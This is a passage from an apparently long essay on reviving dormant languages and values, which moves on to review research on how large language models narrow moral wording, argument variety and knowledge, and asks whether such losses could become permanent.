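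Religious Jews never stopped using *bitahon* in Bahya's sense, so the revival did not have to restore it. People also kept living by most of the other values in Hebrew texts during the centuries when no child grew up speaking the language. They practiced them in prayer, study and family life, with teachers to correct their mistakes. The revival of Hebrew is therefore very good evidence that people can recover a mother tongue, but much weaker evidence that they can recover a lost value.

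### Myaamia, rebuilt from documents

The Miami, who call their people and language Myaamia, lived in what is now Indiana until the United States government forced many of them west in 1846. They settled in Kansas and later in Oklahoma. Their last fluent speakers had died by the 1960s, and no religious community had kept the language in use the way Jews had kept Hebrew.

The written record was unusually rich. French Jesuits compiled large dictionaries of the closely related Illinois dialect around 1700, and about two centuries later fieldworkers recorded words and stories from Miami elders. The priests' spellings left out distinctions that affect meaning, but the linguist David Costa worked out many of them in the late 1980s and 1990s by comparing the old dictionaries with the later notes and with related Algonquian languages that people still spoke.

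Daryl Baldwin, a member of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, learned Myaamia from this material, and he and his wife raised their children with the language. In 2001 the tribe and Miami University in Ohio set up what is now the Myaamia Center, with Baldwin as its director. Its staff publish dictionaries, run summer camps for children and teach tribal members who come to the university.

Some families now use the revived language at home, and many more people use it for greetings, games, songs and prayers. Nearly all of them speak English as their first language, and they have had to coin words for things the Jesuits had never seen. The revived language is probably a hybrid, as Zuckermann would expect.

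Susan Mosley-Howard and colleagues reported in *Niila Myaamia* (2016) that Myaamia students became more likely to graduate after their university began offering them courses on their own heritage. The numbers were small, though, and the students also had financial help and each other's company, so it is hard to tell how much the language itself contributed.

Baldwin and his colleagues say the main gain is closer ties among Myaamia people, who live all over the United States and now have more reasons to meet. These ties have real value, and the participants are the best judges of whether they feel it. It is harder to establish whether their ancestors held the same value. A Miami speaker of 1750 had definite ideas about what cousins owed each other, but a dictionary can preserve the word for "cousin" without recording those obligations.

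### Why Leonard rejects "extinct"

Linguists used to classify Myaamia as extinct. Wesley Leonard, a linguist and a citizen of the Miami Tribe, objected to the term in a 2008 essay, *When Is an "Extinct Language" Not Extinct?* He prefers "sleeping", as does Leanne Hinton, a linguist who has helped California tribes learn their languages from archives.

Leonard's first reason is that "extinct" is inaccurate. The word comes from biology, where it means that a species is gone for good. Nobody can bring back a panda, Krauss's example, from a written description, but the Baldwins were able to use written records of Myaamia to raise their children with the language.

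His other reason is that calling a language extinct does harm. Experts who have declared a language extinct may dismiss its current speakers as pretenders whose language isn't the real one. The label also supports the old story that American Indians have vanished, or can be authentic only by living as they did in the past. Leonard therefore speaks of "reclamation", meaning that a community claims the right to speak its language and sets its own goals for it. On this view, a child who uses Myaamia to talk about a video game is as authentic as an elder who used it to talk about corn.

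Leonard's argument is convincing for languages like his own. But "sleeping" can mislead in the other direction, because it suggests that the whole language still exists and can be revived. A word that no priest or fieldworker wrote down may be lost, along with any judgment that people used it to make.

### Wampanoag and the missionaries' books

The Wampanoag of southeastern Massachusetts had had no fluent speakers of their language for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird began a project to restore it in 1993. She studied linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Ken Hale, who had recorded Damin among the Lardil. She raised her daughter as the first native speaker in generations, and the project later taught young children in the language.

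The largest document available to her was a complete Bible, which the missionary John Eliot published in 1663 with the help of Native translators. It is superb evidence for grammar but much less useful for Wampanoag values, because the translators were trying to express a foreign book in local words. Later readers can see which word the translators thought was closest to "sin", but not what people had blamed each other for before the missionaries came. The Jesuit dictionaries present a similar problem, because priests collected many of the words to preach and hear confessions.

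Wampanoag people also left deeds, wills, letters and petitions in their own language, many from the eighteenth century. These texts are shorter but are better evidence of values, because the writers were arguing on their own behalf about land, inheritance and broken promises. By then, many of the writers were Christians living under English law, so the moral vocabulary even in these papers had already changed.

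### What successful revivals have in common

Rich records seem nearly essential when a language has no speakers left. They mattered far less for the Sun Dance, because the Crow could learn from the Shoshone. A living relative of the lost tradition can save a lot of work. The Crow could hold a full ceremony as soon as Truhujo agreed to direct it, while Myaamia learners needed years of research before they could be confident about pronunciation. But people who learn from neighbors learn the neighbors' version of the tradition. Joseph Raz was hopeful about recovering values from records, and such records are most useful when a living practice has replaced the lost parts of a tradition with something else.

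In all of these cases a community also claimed the tradition as its own. Outsiders can learn a dormant language, as Costa did, but they don't raise children in it and have no authority to coin new words for it. People also needed places to use what they had learned, such as Hebrew schools, the Sun Dance lodge and the Myaamia summer camps. Without them, each learner would have been in the same position as the man in the hut.

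Irish has a large literature, native speakers in the west of Ireland, and a population that regards it as the national language. The state has required schools to teach it since the 1920s. Even these advantages may not be enough to bring a language back into daily use. In the 2022 census, about 1.9 million people said they could speak Irish, but only about 72,000 spoke it every day outside the education system.

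The Irish revival most likely differed from the Hebrew one in how much people needed the language. Jewish immigrants to Palestine arrived speaking Yiddish, Russian, Arabic and Ladino, and Hebrew was the one language they could all claim. Irish people already shared English. The Sun Dance fits the same pattern, since the Crow no longer had enemies to take revenge on but always had relatives who were ill. A revived practice probably needs regular occasions for use, and a value whose occasions have disappeared will come back only with a new purpose.

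These conclusions rest on a biased sample. Successful revivals attract linguists, journalists and film crews, while a class that gives up after two winters may leave only a box of worksheets. Irish is an exception because a government paid for the effort and counted the results. Many forgotten attempts may also have had good records and devoted members. If so, these conditions improve the odds by less than the famous successes suggest. Researchers could estimate the odds better by listing every group that received a grant to revive a language in a given year and visiting all of them twenty years later.

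## What language models do to moral wording

The Myaamia revival depended on what priests and fieldworkers happened to write down. Anyone who later tries to recover a value of the 2020s will depend on what people are writing now, much of it with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. More than a billion people use LLMs every week, most often for help with writing, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026).

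Many researchers worry about homogenization, a measured fall in the variety of what different people write, say or judge. Their evidence covers what models write, what people write with a model's help, and how people speak and judge without one. These are easy to confuse, but a model can produce bland essays that nobody copies, and someone who sends a bland email written with a model's help may still speak bluntly in person. Evidence about unassisted speech and judgment bears most directly on whether people are losing a value, and there is far less of it.

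### How researchers measure variety

*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* notes that texts can vary in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. A common measure of variety in vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words.

Suppose three neighbors each write a 100-word complaint about a man who never returned a ladder. They use 50, 60 and 70 different words, so their ratios are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, with an average of 0.60. The variance is the average squared distance from that figure:

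((−0.10)² + 0² + 0.10²) / 3 = 0.0067

A language model then polishes the complaints, and the ratios become 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The average rises to 0.65, so the typical complaint has a richer vocabulary. But the variance falls to 0.0017, a quarter of its earlier value, because the complaints are more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found this combination in real texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, their measures of complexity rose on average while the variance fell.

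This measure ignores which words people choose, a serious limitation for studying values. If the neighbors had written only "That was stingy," "That was dishonest" and "That was spiteful," each sentence would have three different words out of three, so every ratio would be 1 and the variance would be 0. If a model then changed all three sentences to "That was wrong," both figures would stay the same, even though one thin concept had replaced three thick ones.

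Researchers compare the meanings of texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that software assigns so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Changing "stingy" to "wrong" would probably change a text's embedding, but researchers could not tell from the embeddings whether anything morally important had been lost.

### The same few arguments

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by people and language models on the same public questions. The human essays were 1,039 short ones from 195 debates in The New York Times and 448 longer ones from 61 Boston Review forums. Five language models from different companies wrote 23,381 essays.

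The team called an argument unique if no other essay in the same group and debate made substantially the same one. Larger groups have more chances of a match, so the team calculated the expected share of unique arguments in random samples of equal size. Suppose two of nine writers make the same argument and the other seven all differ. If one of the two is drawn in a sample of five, there is an even chance that the other is left out, so the expected unique rate is eight-ninths, or 89 percent. The rate for five models that all make the same argument is zero.

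In the newspaper debates, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but give up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made much the same argument, but another wrote that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred and that psychology alone can't explain them.

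When the researchers asked for varied answers, the models produced many more arguments, but each still found only about half of the distinct human ones. Together, the five models found 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8 percent of those that only one person had made. Only one model made the point about purification rituals. A value that few people still hold is likely to appear in arguments that only one person makes, so a reader who asks a model for the range of opinion may never see it.

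The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the newspaper invited its contributors, and editors usually choose people who will say different things. Nine people chosen at random would probably repeat each other more often. This is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, but 65.3 percent probably overestimates how varied ordinary opinion is.

### Lessons from stories

Readers also differ in the morals they take from a story. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) gives the example of the ant who refuses to feed the idle grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have plenty should share.

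Researchers took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and machine-translated each summary into all 14 countries' languages. Three people wrote a moral for each of the 196 resulting passages. The researchers then asked several language models to write morals as if they were native speakers from those countries.

The morals GPT-4o and Gemini wrote were closer to a typical human answer than two people's answers were to each other, and human judges preferred them. But the models' morals varied much less from language to language than people's did, and drew on a narrower set of values. The researchers suggest that the models' answers were something like the center of the human answers.

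It is less clear that this center leaves out cultural differences in particular, because the people in the study hardly differed by language. On a scale where identical texts score 1, two morals in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Two in the same language averaged only 0.011 higher, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the human variety was therefore between individuals, and this was mainly what the models failed to reproduce. One story per country is also very little evidence of a culture's values.

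### Moral judgments across countries

Language models' answers can vary less than people's on one moral subject and more on another. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compares one model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with responses to two large surveys, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

The model's answers changed with the language but did not preserve the differences between countries. They were closest to public opinion in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. The model also shrank the differences between WEIRD countries and the rest, while leaving differences within each group largely unchanged.

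The model's answers were strict on anti-civic conduct in every language. Its answers on personal and bioethical questions clustered around typical WEIRD views, but its answers on political violence became more spread out. It is therefore too simple to say that models make moral judgments uniform, at least for this model.

Another study, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, tested whether models can accurately estimate what people in different countries value. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues summarize their study in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (2026). They had survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries about six kinds of moral concern: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They then asked several models how the average person in each country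 would answer the same questions.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models overestimated the moral concerns of people in countries such as Canada and Australia and underestimated them in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The pattern held when the researchers used local languages to survey another 4,666 people in nine countries and to question the models. Zewail says in a statement from her university, UMass Amherst (*Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*), that the models portray people in less WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are."

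The models underestimated how much people in most countries care about purity. Purity covers sanctity and the avoidance of degradation, so it roughly includes chastity and perhaps the monks' dread of accidie. Someone who asked a model how much Moroccans care about purity could get an answer that is too low. They could check it by talking to Moroccans, but nobody could correct the same mistake about a community that no longer exists.

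People answered the survey online, so they may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their neighbors. If so, the models might be further from ordinary opinion in those countries than the study suggests, or closer to it. Guessing what other people value is also a different task from giving a moral judgment, and a model could be good at only one of them.

### Advice about everyday dilemmas

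Models may also favor some values over others when they give advice. For *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 5,728 dilemmas, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, from four advice forums on Reddit. They used GPT-4o to identify the value behind each option and grouped these values under four headings. They then made GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini choose between the options.

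The researchers counted how often models chose one value over another when a dilemma put the two in conflict. All three models consistently chose exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. A model could therefore advise someone to take a distant job when an aunt might have told her to stay near her parents.

But this score records only which option the models chose. The models might have been repeating a preference that was already common on Reddit. They also had to pick one option without explanation, whereas a real adviser could suggest taking the job and coming home every weekend. The consistency across models from three companies is still concerning, because someone who asked a second model would often get the same advice.

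### Essays written with a model's help

Abdulhai and her colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 of them to write without a language model and gave the other 55 access to one, to use as they liked. Heavy use of the model raised the share of essays that took no side by 68.9 percent.

That is a relative increase. For example, if 30 percent of the essays in the group without a model had been neutral, the share among heavy users would have been about 51 percent. GPT-4o, another language model, classified which essays were neutral.

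The figure also comes from a comparison that was only partly randomized. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Of the 55 with access, 28 used it lightly or not at all for writing, and the researchers compared the other 27 with the 45 who had no access. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway.

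Comparing all 55 people with all 45 would avoid this problem, but it would measure the effect of having access to a model, which is probably smaller than the effect of heavy use. If the light users were neutral about as often as the group without a model, access would have raised the neutral share by about a third.

Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as people who wrote unaided. Their situation is a little like that of the parents in the Abrams and Strogatz model of language shift, because each writer gets an acceptable essay and nobody has much reason to object to the loss of variety across all the essays.

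### Edits that change the conclusion

A second part of the study avoids self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and her colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three language models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

The students made fairly small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in much the same direction. The models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent when asked for a general revision, and the essays relied less on personal experience.

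Models sometimes changed an essay's meaning even when researchers asked them only to correct its grammar. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. In its grammar edit, the model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The student was doubtful about the cars, but the edited version seems to favor them once the practical problems are solved.

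The study shows how models change a draft, but no student had a chance to reject the changes. A student who read the edited version carefully would probably have noticed that it reversed her argument, though she might have handed it in if she was in a hurry.

Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting by a model mostly preserved meaning, which seems to contradict this result. In 87 percent of cases, the original and the rewritten text had a similarity score above 0.95. But that score comes from embeddings, and the two sentences about perks and drawbacks could score very high because they share a topic and most of their ideas, even though they reach opposite conclusions. A high score is therefore good evidence that a text is still about the same things, but much weaker evidence that its author would still agree with it.

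The direction of the changes may depend on where a writer comes from. In an experiment with Indian and American participants, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) found that a model's suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. People who already write in those styles lose less of their own style, so a study of Americans alone may underestimate the effect on other writers.

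### Less variety, and weaker clues to loyalty

Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes findings that Sourati and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. The team analyzed more than 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. For each month from 2018, they measured how much these texts varied in complexity.

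After ChatGPT's release, variance began to fall or fell faster in all three kinds of text. The amount of AI-written text helped to predict later falls in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. The abstracts' variance was already falling before ChatGPT appeared, so something besides language models must have made them more alike.

To directly test the effect of rewriting, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro to rewrite 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT's release. They report twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. Variance fell in eleven of them, by as much as half, and rose in one. Companies have since replaced these models, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

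Part of the study used posts by Facebook users who had filled in a questionnaire about their moral concerns. In the original posts, people who cared more about loyalty used slightly more words about friends. After a model rewrote the posts, this link was no longer statistically significant, but the link between caring about purity and using religious words remained.

This contrast calls for caution because the correlation between loyalty and friend-related words was weak to begin with and fell only from 0.075 to 0.060 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one). In a sample of more than 3,600 texts, a correlation of 0.060 would normally still be significant, so the reported loss of significance may reflect how the team ran the test more than a change in the language. The correlation between purity and religious words was much stronger and barely changed, from 0.206 to 0.211, but purity's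 link with words about sanctity lost significance.

In a broader test, which gave a clearer result, the researchers trained software to guess from people's posts whether they scored high or low on each moral concern. Its accuracy score was 0.640 on the original posts and 0.578 on the rewritten ones, compared with 0.521 for random guessing, so rewriting removed about half of the software's advantage over guessing. Rewriting also made the software more likely to label people as having strong moral concerns, regardless of their questionnaire answers.

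The rewriting weakened the evidence of the Facebook users' values that a stranger could find in their posts, which matters for later readers who have only the texts. It doesn't mean that the users became less loyal or stopped understanding loyalty, since they filled in the questionnaire before any model rewrote their posts.

### When reviewers use a model

Scientists who review papers for a conference apply shared standards of good work, so researchers can use their reviews to see whether language models change those standards. According to Abdulhai and her colleagues, detection software classed 21 percent of the reviews for a leading AI conference in 2026 as written by language models, although the organizers had forbidden such reviews.

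The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and another by a model, and used GPT-4o to list the strengths and weaknesses each review mentioned. The human reviewers were 58 percent more likely to criticize a paper for lack of clarity. The models were 136 percent more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results.

Nobody in the field decided to care less about clarity, though reproducibility is a good standard and some scientists may welcome the extra attention to it. Young researchers learn what counts as good work partly from the reviews they receive, much as a novice monk learned from an older one. If models write many of those reviews, the reviews will convey a somewhat different standard. The study does not track whether young researchers adopt it, and the detection software can mistake a person's review for a model's.

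### Speaking and judging without a model

Some words typical of language models seem to have spread into speech. Yakura and colleagues (2024), whom Abdulhai and her co-authors cite, found that people were beginning to adopt the models' language patterns in speech. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that words ChatGPT tends to use, including "delve", "meticulous", "boast" and "comprehend", are becoming more common in everyday conversation.

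This is some evidence that models affect the language people produce without them, but words go in and out of fashion for many reasons, and a speaker at a conference may be reading a script that a model helped to write. The effect on a few conspicuous words is also weak evidence about the rest of people's vocabulary.

Two of the words on the list can express thick concepts. "Meticulous" describes someone as careful and usually praises them for it, so its spread might be a small gain for moral language. "Boast" used to be mainly a criticism of people who talk too proudly about themselves, but ChatGPT often uses it without criticism, the way travel brochures do when they say a town "boasts" two museums. A rise in "boast" could therefore hide a decline in its moral sense. Counts of "honor" in old books are hard to interpret for the same reason.

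*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites research in which voice assistants led users to soften their accents or choose more socially desirable ways of speaking. This describes how people talk to a device, and they may go straight back to their usual accent with a friend.

The evidence about moral judgment is thinner still. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which language models shifted readers' beliefs, but someone can change her mind about a policy after reading a persuasive essay and keep the same moral concepts. Abdulhai and her co-authors mention a study that followed people over time and linked AI use to reduced mental activity. The study was about the effort of writing essays and did not test whether people had become worse at telling a loyal friend from an obedient one.

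None of the studies described here tracks how people use thick moral concepts over time, so their results are compatible with either a decline in people's grasp of these concepts or no change. This question can be studied directly, and other researchers may already have done so.

A useful experiment would randomly assign some people to write their everyday messages with a model for a year and others to write them unaided. At the start and the end, everyone would judge the same unfamiliar cases without help, such as a man who lends his brother money and then tells the whole family about it. The researchers would record whether people called him generous, boastful or merely "inappropriate", and whether they could explain their choice to someone who disagreed. A year might be too short to reveal much, because adults learned most of their moral words long before they used a language model. Studying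 children who are still learning those words would reveal more.

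## Whether AI could make the loss of values permanent

Even if an experiment showed that language models weaken people's grasp of moral words, it would not show that any value was gone for good. People can let a word slip and relearn it. The argument that AI could make such a loss permanent has five steps:

1. People who use AI express their moral judgments in a narrower range of words.
2. They stop using some thick concepts in their own judgments.
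3. The practices that those concepts guided lapse.
4. The records, people and institutions that remain are too little to restore them.
5. No outside community still lives by them.

Someone who is "beholden" has accepted a favor and still owes something for it. Suppose people let models write their thank-you notes, and the models write "I really appreciate it" rather than "I'm beholden to you". After some years people might stop thinking of themselves as beholden, and then stop returning favors. Their grandchildren might find the word in novels, not understand why being beholden worried anyone, and have no neighbors who could explain it.

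The homogenization studies support only the first of the five steps, and only for some kinds of writing. All five steps together are also less likely than any one of them. If, for illustration, each step had a 70 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, all five would happen about 17 percent of the time. That figure applies to a single concept. Any language has many thick concepts, so even a low chance for each could add up to some permanent losses.

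### A loop between models and their users

The narrowing might reinforce itself, because AI models learn from people who have already learned from AI models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop mathematically. In its model, people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity from their own imperfect measurements, and they tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice and pass their inflated confidence back to the AI.

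Whether the loop runs out of control depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief, λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, and N − 1 the number of people. Confidence that one person passes to the AI is multiplied by λ₁. It then reaches N − 1 people, each of whom multiplies it by λ₂. After one round trip, the amount in circulation has changed by a factor of:

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂

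If the number of people multiplied by both weights is more than 1, recycled confidence grows faster than new evidence, and the group becomes certain of something false. For 100 people with both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group finds the truth. Raising both weights to 0.11 increases the product to 1.21, and the group locks in an error.

With a billion users, the product would exceed the limit at almost any fixed level of trust. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to discount opinions more as a group grows. The AI's trust in each user could also depend on the number of users. If it divided a fixed amount of trust equally among them, so that λ₁ was 1/(N − 1), the number of users would cancel out and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

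The team also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. They discussed questions from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether a falling population would be good for future generations. The group ended up near one extreme on each question. Their agreement is not very surprising, because one model played all of them and they never encountered anything in the world that could change their minds.

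The real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on the 2.5 percent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. On their main measure, the trend turned downward each time a new version of a model replaced an old one, but over the whole year variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures showed a decline after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage, which seems right.

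None of this shows anyone losing a concept. People who wrongly agreed that the sun goes around the earth could still understand someone who denied it. A town could agree that nobody is beholden for a lift to the airport and still know what "beholden" means. The equations also assume that people never talk to each other, which leaves out the main way they learn thick concepts. Qiu and colleagues think fact-checking is one of the forces that might prevent lock-in. The only close equivalent for values is another person who objects that you are using a word wrongly.

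### When cheap answers replace rare knowledge

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, studies a different problem, in which people neglect rare ideas because common ones have become easier to get. He represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 learners can each take a random draw from the whole curve, take one from an AI version with the tails cut off, or take no draw. The model deducts less from a learner's payoff for an AI draw than for a full one. The public's picture of the world comes from the 100 most recent draws. Learners gain more when they bring that picture closer to the truth, so looking for neglected ideas should become more rewarding.

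With no discount on AI, the public picture ended up 0.09 from the truth, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. When AI was 20 percent cheaper the distance was 0.22, and when it was half price the distance was 0.40. (Peterson describes the last result as 3.2 times further from the truth, but his own figures imply more than four times.)

These results depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40 percent of the curve. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The second is that every ten rounds a new generation treats the public picture as complete and searches only within it. Without this turnover, the tails became thinner, but the problem did not keep getting worse.

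The assumption about generations is the more believable one for values. Adults who stop saying "beholden" still know the word, but a child who never hears it doesn't know there is anything to look for. The reward for finding neglected ideas may also motivate people less when those ideas are values, because people usually have to understand the point of a concept before they can see what they would gain from it.

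On the other hand, models can produce more rare ideas than they usually do. Peterson asked several models what human well-being depends on. Across all his prompts, Aristotle came up 4,779 times and *ubuntu*, an African idea of shared humanity, 126 times. When the prompt named a particular region, mentions were spread much more evenly, so users could find rare traditions if they already knew which region to ask about.

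Economists have modeled the loss of effort as well as the loss of variety. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis, which helps her patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. If an AI gives her the diagnosis, the patient may do just as well, but she adds nothing to that shared knowledge. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), general knowledge can eventually vanish this way if the AI is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own effort. Doctors who keep working through cases out of professional duty or curiosity would prevent the collapse. Many communities, including monks and religious Jews, treat the study of their values as this kind of duty.

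People can also escape by noticing that a borrowed answer has failed. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could copy from an AI but relearned things for themselves when the copy didn't work. This was enough to make easy copying benefit the whole population. A fisherman given bad advice about where to fish finds out when he catches nothing, but someone given bad advice about whether she owes a neighbor for a favor may not notice unless the neighbor complains.

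### Whether people would lose the skill of judging

Moral deskilling, a term used by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, might connect narrower wording to a weaker grasp of concepts. Vallor (2014) argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that information technology could wear away moral skills, which people need to develop practical wisdom and good character. Green applies the idea to AI in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* and defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of practice.

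Suppose a woman's brother has sold a watch she gave him. If she asks a friend about it, they may argue over whether he was ungrateful, thoughtless or just short of money. She gets some advice, and both of them get practice in telling these explanations apart. If she asks a model instead, the advice may be just as good, but she gets less practice and her friend gets none. Like the doctor's diagnosis, the conversation between friends benefits people who weren't looking for an answer.

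Vallor thinks technology could also improve moral skills, though she doubts that market and cultural forces currently favor this. For example, the woman could use a model that prompts her to choose the word that fits her brother and then makes her defend her choice. This could also help people who have no friend to ask.

Deskilling could plausibly lead people to stop using thick concepts, but there is hardly any direct evidence that language models cause it. People can also be out of practice with a concept without having lost it. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking adults who use models heavily to stop for several months, then testing whether their judgment recovered. A quick recovery would suggest that the adults had kept their concepts, but it would be little evidence about children who had never acquired them.

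### Whether the practices would lapse

History offers better evidence that technology can change moral practices. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, describe six ways it can do so: adding options, making decisions easier or harder, enabling new relationships, altering what people expect of each other, shifting power between them, and changing how they see a situation. For example, being out of the house was once a good excuse for missing a call, but since cell phones arrived, people have had to explain why they didn't answer. Danaher and Sætra do not assume that technology is ever the decisive cause, since ideologies and institutions also change morality.

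Language models could change practices in the same way. A letter of condolence comforts people partly because somebody struggled to write it. If a model can write one in seconds, a letter no longer shows that anyone made that effort, and people may stop sending them. The practice would then fail before the words did, the reverse of the order in the five-step argument. The Crow lost the counting of coups in this order too. Researchers who watched only for changes in wording could notice the loss of a practice too late.

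Contraception may be the nearest precedent for a technology helping to end a moral concept. In *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, Hopster and colleagues (2023) write that growing secularization, individualism and access to contraceptives in the 1960s led most people to conclude that purity, chastity and temperance were no longer useful concepts. "Most people" is too strong, since surveys still find concern about purity in many countries, and many religious communities teach chastity. But the example shows how a technology can remove one of the reasons for a practice, because contraceptives made sex less likely to lead to pregnancy. It also suggests that wording plays a minor part, since chastity lost influence without anyone having to remove the word "chaste" from what people wrote.

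Hopster and his co-authors use "conceptual disruption" to mean a challenge to a concept that may lead people to revise it. For example, people may lack a word for something new, or find that two old words both seem to fit. This approach works well for robots that seem half alive. It is less useful for a concept like being beholden, which people might stop using without any such difficulty.

### New concepts in place of old ones

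Technology also gives people moral concepts they didn't have before. Once mechanical ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, doctors and ethicists developed the concept of brain death. Hopster and Rueda (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, use the examples of brain death and reproductive autonomy to argue that technologies have many of their moral effects through concepts. Hopster and colleagues give sustainability and privacy as other examples of new concepts, and date the concept of privacy to the late nineteenth century.

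AI will probably lead people to form new concepts too. People already need a word for the fault of sending a friend a heartfelt message that a model wrote. If they settle on one and argue about whether it covers a message the sender edited, they will have formed a new thick concept.

The appearance of new moral concepts such as privacy is a good reason to doubt that moral language as a whole will shrink, but particular values could still disappear for good. The concept of privacy did not bring back the gentleman's honor. New concepts can even make old ones harder to recover if people use them in the same cases and feel that nothing is missing. For example, someone who learns to ask whether a friend's thank-you note is "authentic" may never wonder whether the friend still owes her anything.

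### Models trained only on old books

AI could help most by ensuring that enough remains to restore a lost value. Future readers will have far more writing from the 2020s than anyone has from Evagrius's Egypt, and software that can search it. But as Peterson points out, archived information is useless if everyone thinks it isn't worth looking for.

Researchers have also begun to train language models only on text written before a certain date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. They then taught the model to answer questions using replies from the old texts, to keep out modern habits of speech. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models for Polish before 1918. It also describes another family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A historian could put the same insult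 to each model in such a family and compare the answers.

The 1913 model is still a poor guide to its period. In a test, it could give the correct year and some further information for only 6.2 percent of earlier historical events. Nearly 98 percent of its text came from books in Harvard's library, so it reflects the people who wrote books and the librarians who chose them. It also had some information from after 1913, including about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, because some journals that began before 1913 continued for decades. The researchers could catch that mistake easily, but they warn that later social values might have slipped in as well, and these are much harder to detect. If the model's answers about honor were slightly too modern, they would mislead a historian studying what people of the period thought about it.

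Most of the values at risk are also documented in far fewer than 54 billion tokens of text. The written record of Myaamia is rich for a language that had lost all its speakers, but it is tiny by comparison.

### A concept, or only its record

Suppose a better model used the vocabulary of the duel perfectly. Readers could use it to find out whether a remark at dinner was an insult, whom the insulted man should send as his second, and what sort of apology would be enough. It would be more useful than old books on dueling because readers could ask about cases the books never mention.

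Researchers could test such a model as a historian can test herself, by holding back half of the recorded quarrels and checking whether it predicts how people judged them. A model that scored well would have part of what A. W. Moore calls a disengaged grasp of the concept. It would lack an engaged grasp, because it has no honor to lose and no peers whose contempt it needs to avoid. By Cora Diamond's standard it would grasp the concept even less, because it takes no part in the life that gave the concept its point.

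A fluent language model preserves a record of a lost concept in an unusually helpful form, and it could correct learners' mistakes, which a dictionary can't. The concept could come back into use, but only if people learned it from the model and began to expect each other to live by it.

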